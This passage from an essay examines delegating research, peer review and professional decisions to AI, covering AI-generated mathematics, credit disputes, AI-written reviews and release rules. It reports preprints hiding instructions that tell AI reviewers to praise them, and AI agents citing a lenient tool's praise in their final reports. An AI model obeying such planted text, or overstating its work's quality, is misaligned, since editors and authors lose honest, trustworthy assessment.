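A group of nine prominent mathematicians had tried to set terms for the release a week earlier. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), describes the usual norm that mathematicians who publish a paper should understand its argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. They also travel to other universities to explain it and answer questions. The group objects that a person can now publish an argument without being able to do any of this.

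OpenAI meets one part of that norm as a company. It corrects mistakes, keeps the old versions public, and has promised to withdraw what it can't repair. An organisation can do this better than an individual. But OpenAI released many results before anyone had fully verified them. Its representative told Retraction Watch that this was true of about half, a figure that Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats. The mathematician who couldn't follow the proof of his favourite problem can report an error, but it may be that nobody at OpenAI understands the argument any better than he does. The company plans to pay for workshops where other people can work through such arguments.

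This arrangement is reasonable if mathematicians want the results enough to explain them. The Association for Human Mathematics doesn't think they should. It has called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It would have been simpler and better to start with the results that had been checked in Lean, as the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend suggested, and to hold back each of the others until a named person had checked it.

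### Credit for an enzyme

Anthropic's announcement of a biological discovery shows how far credit for a finding can be separated from responsibility for it. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as a strange pattern of repeats. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed.

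*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, credits the discovery to the agents in its title, but its six named authors are all people at Anthropic. Listing only people follows the journals' rule, though it looks a little odd for the six to answer for a discovery they attribute to the agents. They chose the problem and planned the search, and people carried out every laboratory experiment, so the six easily count as contributors.

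A scientist at the University of Copenhagen then objected, saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic denied that this explained the discovery.

If the Copenhagen team had found the system first but Claude never drew on their work, both groups made the discovery and can divide the credit by the usual customs about priority. If Claude did draw on it, much of the credit belongs to the Copenhagen team. With a human rival, the team could ask what she had read and when, and her university could investigate if her answers were unconvincing. Claude's account of where its idea came from would prove very little. Yoon and colleagues have transcripts in which Claude identifies the repeats by looking directly at the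 DNA. These are good evidence that it noticed the repeats during the search, but weaker evidence about why it was disposed to notice them, which depends on training data that only Anthropic can inspect.

Only the six authors and their employer can answer, and they have a commercial interest in one of the answers because a paper that credits an AI system also advertises it. They can declare this conflict of interest and let outsiders examine the records, whereas COPE worries about conflicts that an AI tool can't declare.

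OpenAI has faced a similar accusation. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which it denied. Such disputes affect what researchers are willing to share, whether or not the allegations are true. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. It is therefore sensible for each researcher to keep quiet about promising ideas, but the whole field loses if everyone does so.

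### Illusions of understanding

Even if every manuscript were correct and all credit were correctly assigned, some people would still think that science had lost something. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett make the best-known case for this in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warn of a phase in which "we produce more but understand less".

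They describe three illusions that can arise when researchers use AI. A biologist whose software predicts how proteins fold may believe she understands folding, when she only has good predictions. A psychologist who uses a language model in place of human participants may think she is exploring every hypothesis, when she is exploring only those that can be tested with the model. A committee that lets software choose between grant applications may think it has removed bias, when it has adopted the standpoint built into the software. The second and third illusions could spread through a field if everyone uses the same tools.

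Their paper makes its argument without an experiment, but other studies give it some support. Two designers in the study of data-science work submitted complete notebooks that they couldn't explain. Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined the narrowing of research in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), which analysed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-based research covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. These findings are suggestive at best, because scientists who take up AI may differ from the others in many ways, and most of the tools in those papers were older than today's chatbots.

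Science has relied for decades on results that no single person fully understands. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that a physics paper with 99 authors depended on more expertise than any one of them had. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry in algebra, fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers. If knowing a result required one person to understand all of it, nobody would know these results.

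This reply shows that no one person needs to understand the whole, but it doesn't quite address the case that worries Messeri and Crockett. Someone understood each part of the physics paper, so a puzzled colleague could find that person and ask. A proof generated from a single prompt may contain parts that nobody has ever understood. People can then collectively understand less, even though no individual understands less than before.

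Defenders can answer that understanding may come later, as people study a correct proof and AI systems help explain it. That seems right, but someone has to want to do that work. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real product is human understanding of mathematics, and complained that the profession rewarded proving theorems far more than explaining them. If models now prove more of the theorems, that imbalance becomes a larger mistake. Harvard CMSA therefore recommends that universities change what they reward and that the field publish more exposition.

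How much a missing explanation matters also depends on the result. Patients can benefit from a drug without an explanation of how it works, as they do with lithium, but a pure mathematician who wants a theorem only to understand it loses much more.

### Where the reasoning is the product

In the humanities it is often hard to separate the result from the reasoning. In the early 1970s the historians Keith Thomas and Alan Macfarlane argued that many English witchcraft accusations began with a refusal of charity. A villager turned away a poor neighbour, felt guilty, and blamed her when something went wrong. The summary "accusations often followed refused charity" leaves out most of what made their work worth reading. It omits how they weighed the court records, which motives they found believable, and which other explanations they ruled out. Later historians disputed parts of the account by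 arguing with that reasoning, and a proof checker such as Lean could not have done this for them.

A historian can still delegate a good deal. Software that reads seventeenth-century handwriting saves her months, and she can check any transcription against the page. Delegating search is riskier because she won't notice records the software failed to find. If a system also proposes the interpretation, it takes over the part of the work that her readers want from her.

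Someone could object that the quality of reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote it. A valid argument in ethics doesn't become invalid when we learn that a chatbot wrote it, and readers have learned a lot from anonymous books. If an AI system's essay on *Hamlet* makes people notice something that really is in the play, they are better off for having read it.

This is largely correct about arguments that readers can check themselves, but much of the humanities also depends on the author's word. When a historian writes that hardly any of the 300 witness statements she read mention the Devil, few readers will go to the archive. They rely on her having read the statements and on her sense of what counts as a mention. A critic who calls a poem moving is partly reporting how it affected her. The philosopher Richard Wollheim held that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience.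 On that view, an AI system without experiences can imitate such a judgement but can't make one.

Readers also follow a scholar's work over years to see how she responds to criticism and where she changes her mind. If she signs an essay that software reasoned out for her, they will be mistaken about what she thinks, even if the essay is excellent. Honest labelling removes much of this objection, because the objection is to the signature. Readers may well not want the labelled essay, though, especially if they have already read several on *Hamlet* that week.

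### Reviews written by AI

Scholars have also started to delegate peer review to AI. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of about 76,000 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In a survey of about 1,600 academics that the publisher Frontiers released the following month, just over half said they had used AI when reviewing. These figures are compatible because the survey also counts reviewers who used AI only to tidy their grammar.

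Human reviewers set a modest standard for quality. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, another of these conferences, had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee picked a quarter of the papers at random, the second would reject about three-quarters of the first's choices, so reviewers do better than chance but are still inconsistent.

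AI seems to help as an assistant in peer review. The organisers of ICLR 2025 gave reviewers private AI feedback on about 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague or mistaken comments. About 27% of the reviewers who received it revised their reviews, and people who compared the versions without knowing which was which usually found the revised ones more informative. For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of nearly 23,000 papers. Authors and committee members surveyed afterwards rated the AI reviews above the human ones on technical accuracy and other criteria.

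The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues look less impressive in detail. They raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but mixed fatal objections with trivial ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer correctly rejected the papers in every round, but a program that rejected everything would have been just as accurate. Another tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its praise in their final reports. Authors can also try to exploit these tools. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably.

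AI conferences have set different rules for using AI in peer review. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for its 2026 meeting if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the review. AAAI left scores and decisions to people. ICML divided its 2026 reviewers into two groups. One had agreed not to use language models, and the other could use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The organisers hid instructions in the papers to make a language model insert particular phrases into any review it wrote. They caught about 500 reviewers breaking their promise not to use AI, and rejected nearly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

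That penalty did not depend on the quality of the reviews, some of which may have been better than what the reviewers would have written. Authors never learn who reviewed their paper, but the editor knows and can ask a reviewer why he thinks the main experiment is flawed, then weigh his answer against the authors' reply. She can decide how much to trust an AI review if it is labelled. But when a reviewer pastes one in under his own name, she believes that a colleague has read the paper, and may not find out otherwise until she asks him about it.

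## Tests for deciding which tasks to delegate

An editor might let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to judge the paper. A hospital might let software change an insulin dose but not the blood sugar target. Both have split a job and delegated only part of it. Organisations often decide what to delegate out of habit or fear of lawsuits. Researchers have proposed more systematic methods, which differ mainly in whose judgements they collect.

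### Who rates the tasks

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed members of the public about which tasks they would delegate to AI. Lubars and Tan expected four factors to affect the choice: how motivated a person is to do the task herself, how difficult it is, how risky it is, and how much she trusts the AI. Each respondent rated one of 100 tasks on these factors, ranging from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a partner, and then chose how much of it to hand over.

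In a survey about 100 tasks, most people wanted a human to lead and the AI to assist, and full automation wasn't the average preference for any task. Trust predicted their choices best. Risk, which included whether someone should answer for mistakes, didn't predict them reliably. This is weak evidence against the idea that accountability decides what people will delegate, because only about ten people rated each task and they agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance.

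In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,500 American workers how much they wanted AI to take over tasks in their own occupations, and asked 52 AI experts how much of each task it could handle. The paper uses these answers to sort 844 tasks into zones. The "red light" zone, for example, contains tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep. Both groups also rated tasks on a Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where AI does the task alone, to H5, where AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

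Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks, mostly to free up time for more valuable work, but nobody surveyed their clients. A nurse may be glad to hand over the explanation of side effects, while her patient would rather hear it from her. The middle of the scale, H3, is also a problem because it describes an equal partnership that outperforms either side alone. Workers in 45% of occupations wanted this level most often. In experiments, however, such teams have on average done worse than the better of the two partners, so the partnership many workers want may not exist.

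In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two of Anthropic's language models rate how much of each of the 18,796 tasks in an American government database an AI agent available in October 2026 could do. *The Delegation Divide* weights the tasks by employment in 146 countries and estimates that people could delegate at least part of the work in tasks that take up 35.2% of the world's working time, but all of the work in tasks that take up only 2.5%.

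The raters also recorded four barriers separately, one of which is that law, licensing or liability requires a human to do the task or sign for it. This barrier applies to about 45% of professionals' work and 11% of clerical work. Keeping it separate is sensible because it would remain even if a better model closed the gap in ability.

The separation isn't complete, though. The raters were supposed to ignore what the law allows, but the paper's own example keeps radiology reports below full delegation because a radiologist must sign them. People who rated a sample of 300 tasks thought an agent could fully take over 50 of them, and the models put 42 of those one level lower. Nearly all of the disagreement was about whether someone still had to check the result. The 2.5% figure therefore depends heavily on an assumption about when checking is necessary, which is what an organisation most needs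 to know when deciding whether to delegate. The main rater's average rating also rose from 1.04 to 1.53, on a scale from 0 to 3, when the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools.

### Releasing answers without review

A hospital or a bank can't use any of these ratings to show that its own system is good enough. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a method for doing that. In the setup they study, one AI model writes an answer and another, the verifier, scores it. The first model revises the answer until it reaches a passing score or runs out of attempts. A release rule consists of a passing score and a maximum number of attempts. The organisation releases answers that pass and sends the rest to an expert. It chooses its rule as follows:

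1. It decides what error rate it will tolerate among released answers, say 5%, and what risk it will accept of picking a rule that exceeds this rate, say 10%.
2. It runs the system on pilot tasks, with a randomly chosen passing score for each, and an expert marks every answer that passes as right or wrong.
3. For each rule, it calculates how likely the experts would be to find so few errors if the rule's true error rate were 5%.
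4. It approves the rules for which this probability is low enough, with a stricter standard the more rules it tests.
5. It uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it can't approve any, experts continue to handle everything.

Suppose experts check 100 answers that one rule would release, and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the true rate is probably lower. If they find one error, the comparable figure is the chance of finding one or none, which is 3.7%. That would be fairly convincing for a single rule, but an organisation testing 30 rules at once could easily have a bad one do this well by chance.

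The method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the chosen rule's error rate is within the 5% limit. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows how either model works and the verifier's scores are unreliable, because it depends only on the experts' marks.

Cho and Sun tried the method on about 8,500 questions about company financial reports. With 1,000 evaluations it released an average of 2.5% of answers, and with 5,000 it released 24%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. They also tried releasing answers whenever the verifier gave several high scores in a row, without consulting experts. With a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95 out of 1, this released 77% to 87% of answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong. The marks in these tests came from a benchmark's answer key and a corrected grading program, so we don't know how well the method works with busy experts who sometimes make mistakes.

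Proving that a rule is safe can take far more evidence than finding a safe rule. On a harder set of questions, only about 1.5% of the answers released under the strictest rule were wrong, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it under a 5% limit. The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In a simulation, 600 evaluations were enough when the gap was five percentage points, but 16,300 were needed when it was one point. Cho and Sun prove that no other method offering the same guarantees can avoid this growth.

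The evaluations also have to save at least as much time as they take. If marking a pilot answer takes as long as reviewing a real one, an organisation that releases 24% of its answers without review must handle about 21,000 further questions to recover the time it spent on 5,000 evaluations. A bank with millions of routine enquiries could do that, but an office that writes 40 policy memos a year could not.

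### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit applies to all released answers taken together. If a tenth of a bank's customers write in a language the system handles badly, the system could get 32% of their answers wrong and 2% of everyone else's, and still meet the limit. The method also counts every error equally, regardless of how much harm it causes.

The guarantee also assumes that future tasks resemble the pilot tasks and that neither model changes. If the supplier updates a model, or customers start asking about a new kind of mortgage, the bank needs new evaluations. The method works only for tasks with clear standards, in Moor's sense, because experts have to mark each answer right or wrong.

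Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee doesn't give a customer who gets a wrong answer anyone to talk to. Cho and Sun leave accountability and human oversight to future research. The bank would still need someone with the power to reopen released answers, and that person's time would reduce the saving.

### Cheap checks and transferable responsibility

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, make responsibility part of the test. Their theory covers which work organisations will hand to outside AI suppliers as AI agents make it easier to combine services. It predicts that an organisation will hand over a task when it can cheaply verify the output and when responsibility for the output can move to someone else. If either condition fails, the organisation will keep control of the evidence, the review and the sign-off.

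Copying figures from standard invoices meets both conditions. A court brief is harder to delegate. A lawyer can easily check that every case it cites exists, but she remains responsible for the brief however good the check was. Many jobs include both kinds of task, so a law firm might outsource citation checking and keep the legal opinion in-house.

These conditions can change. Responsibility becomes easier to transfer if an insurer agrees to cover a supplier's errors or a trusted body certifies its product. Automated investment advice developed under the existing rules for registered advisers, which kept a firm responsible for the advice.

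Hydari and Muzaffar also identify a problem they call "rule debt". Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to refer any insurance claim above £5,000 to a person. That instruction is now company policy, but nobody has recorded it, tested it or taken responsibility for it. A year later the company lowers the limit to £3,000 in its manual, but the agent keeps using £5,000. A claimant who contests a decision may then get an explanation based on a rule the agent never followed.

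The theory is plausible, but Hydari and Muzaffar support it with illustrations rather than data. It is also incomplete as a guide to what organisations ought to delegate, because a supplier can accept responsibility only to its client, as Deloitte did in Australia. An organisation should therefore ask whether the people affected by the work could hold to account whoever takes over responsibility for it.

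### Objections about performance and objections of principle

People may object to automating a job because they think the machine will do it badly, or because they think a machine shouldn't do it at all. If AI keeps improving, only the second kind of objection should last. Simon Friis and James Riley, of Harvard Business School, tried to separate the two objections in a large American survey. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the start of their abstract, which describes 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations by a sample of people chosen to match the census.

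*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that respondents accepted automating about 30% of occupations with today's AI. The figure rose to 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a human. Between 94% and 96% supported using AI to assist people. Friis and Riley found that people morally objected to automating about 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, no matter how much AI improved. That leaves roughly 30% of occupations that people neither accepted automating nor ruled out on principle.

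Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) summarises Riley's view that resistance to automation comes mainly from doubts about feasibility, not from a belief that it devalues human work. The survey supports this for most occupations. But people are poor at predicting how they'll feel about technology they haven't used, and those who approve of automating an occupation in general may not accept being refused a benefit when nobody can explain why.

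Moral objections can fade too. In the nineteenth century, many people thought life insurance was indecent because it put a price on a life, but today parents buy it out of duty. So even the 12% may shrink, and its current size is weak evidence about what is right.

How much an attitude should count depends on whose life it concerns. If a grieving man wants to talk to a human counsellor, he shouldn't have to justify it, and a health service should try to provide one. His neighbour's distaste for AI counsellors is a much weaker reason to deny one to a woman who wants it and can't afford a human. Even if most people are happy for software to assess benefit claims, a claimant still has the same right to ask why hers failed.

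Courts and public rules are a partial exception, because citizens have to decide together how they will be governed. They could reasonably vote to keep human judges even if software were equally accurate. Their reasons would still be open to criticism, and we learn more from examining those reasons than from counting who holds them.

### Six questions

These frameworks and the earlier findings on accountability and skill suggest six questions to ask before delegating a task. The table gives the answers for three tasks: adjusting insulin within limits a doctor has set, writing a policy memo for a minister, and reviewing the research on a topic.

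| Question | Insulin dose | Policy memo | Literature review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the output be checked? | Yes, against later blood-sugar readings | The facts can, but not the recommendation | Yes for the studies included, less easily for those missed |
| Is an error reversible? | Usually, but a large overdose can kill | Until the minister acts on it | Until other people rely on it |
| Does the task choose between values? | Not much, within the doctor's limits | Yes | Somewhat, in deciding what counts as good evidence |
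| Who can give reasons? | The doctor for the limits, the company for the dose | The official, if she weighed the options herself | The named author, if she read the studies |
| Can the affected person contest it? | Yes, by calling the clinic | Rarely, because few people ever see it | Yes, any reader can publish a criticism |
| Does the capacity to do it survive? | Yes, if clinicians still set some doses themselves | Perhaps not, if juniors stop drafting | Perhaps not, if students stop reading |

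Some answers change how much the others matter, so adding them up would be a mistake. For instance, checking the output first matters less if an error is easy to reverse. If the task involves choosing between values, there may be no correct answer to check against, so it matters more who can give reasons and who can object. Moor would bar computers only from choosing our basic values, but the question about values also covers smaller trade-offs.

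The question about capacity is the easiest to ignore. A clinic that delegates all its insulin dosing can truthfully say that plenty of doctors elsewhere still know how to do it. If every clinic delegates for that reason, this will stop being true, so a professional body has to ask the question for all of them.

Insulin adjustment does well on these tests, and systems such as UpDoc already do it. The main weakness is that the check, a blood sugar reading, comes after the patient has taken the dose. A good design would therefore limit the size of each change as well as the maximum dose. If the software can add only two units at a time, the next reading will usually reveal a mistake while it's still small. If a patient often forgets to measure her blood sugar, this check is unreliable, and her doctor should probably go back to approving each change.

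The memo is less suitable for full delegation than it seems. Suppose a minister asks whether to give 16- to 18-year-olds free bus travel. Software can collect the costs, summarise what happened in other cities and draft the options, and an official can check all of that. But recommending that the money be spent on buses rather than road repairs favours some people over others, as does leaving out the option of offering free travel only to poorer families. The teenagers and drivers affected never see the memo, so they can object only to the minister's eventual decision.

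The official should therefore list the options before she reads the draft, write the recommendation herself, and be able to tell the minister, without consulting the software, what would change her mind.

Whether to delegate a literature review depends on why someone wants it. Suppose a researcher needs to know whether banning phones in schools improves grades. Software can screen thousands of abstracts, and she can check that the studies it cites exist and that it describes them accurately. To estimate how many relevant studies it missed, she can take 20 she already knows and count how many it finds. If it finds 18, it may be catching about 90% of all relevant studies, though with a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 99%. The estimate may also be too high, because the studies she knows are probably the famous ones, which are easier to find.

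That may be good enough if she needs the review for a decision next month. But if a doctoral student is writing the same review as the first chapter of her thesis, she should do most of the reading herself, because that is how she learns the field. Any rating of "literature review" as a task would be the same for both cases.

### When there is no professional

The questions conflict most sharply where there are too few professionals. Suppose families in a district bring 1,000 feverish children to clinics each month, 20 of whom have an infection that will kill them without hospital treatment. The only doctor has time to examine 100 children. If she sees whoever comes first, she'll find about two of the 20. Software that can assess every child would flag 80, including 14 of the seriously ill ones. If hospital treatment would save every seriously ill child who is identified, about 12 more children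 would die each month under a rule that a doctor must judge every case.

The general argument goes like this:

1. In some places, no qualified person will judge a case in time.
2. A system acting alone would save some people who would otherwise die.
3. Requiring human judgement keeps the system out without supplying a human.
4. So the requirement costs lives.

This argument is strong, and concern for accountability doesn't defeat it. A parent whose child is dying would hardly refuse the software because nobody could explain its reasoning. In 2021 the World Health Organization accepted a similar argument for tuberculosis, saying that software may replace human readers when screening the chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. A laboratory test can then correct the software's false alarms, but it can't help a patient whose X-ray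 the software wrongly cleared.

However, the argument often doesn't require removing the doctor. In the imaginary district, she could examine the 80 children the software flags, send the 14 to hospital and spare the other 66 families the journey. The software would still decide alone about the other 920 children, six of whom are seriously ill. This would replace the doctor's judgment in most cases, but it would save more children than having her examine only the first 100.

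The second premise also needs evidence from the place in question. People without the software usually have another option, such as a nurse, a pharmacist or a day's bus trip to a clinic, and a system that wrongly reassures them could be worse than these. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult didn't establish that patients did better, even with trained clinicians acting on its advice.

AI systems can also be poorly suited to the place where they are used. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 people in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses in 2023. Drafting was rarely the hard part for them, and more of their effort went into checking drafts and correcting errors about local language, institutions and places before a client saw the work. Today's systems are better, and the interviewees were office workers, but a medical system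 that misunderstood how local people describe a fever would need the same kind of correction, and nobody would be there to make it.

Places without experts will struggle to test such a system because Cho and Sun's method depends on experts' marks, but they would need the experts only temporarily. At five minutes each, 5,000 evaluations would take one doctor about ten weeks. A health ministry that can't permanently staff 200 clinics may well be able to borrow a doctor for that long, though it would have to repeat the test whenever the system or the patients changed.

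Critics of the third premise say that requiring a human doctor can eventually increase the supply of doctors, because it puts pressure on governments to train more. Cheap software might relieve that pressure and leave poor districts with machines for good, while richer ones keep their doctors. This is a serious worry, but keeping the requirement would leave today's patients without care for the sake of future ones. A better response is to permit the software for a few years at a time and renew permission only if the government is training doctors.

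A shortage of doctors can justify letting software decide cases that no human will see, but it doesn't justify leaving patients with nobody to complain to. Even a very poor health service may be able to afford a doctor to take complaints by phone. If one patient in 50 contests a decision, and each complaint takes as long as an ordinary consultation, that doctor can cover 50 times as many patients as she could if she judged every case.

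An employer who created the shortage can't rely on this argument either. If a city hospital dismisses its radiologists and then says its patients need software because nobody is available to read their scans, it should have to show that it couldn't have kept the radiologists.
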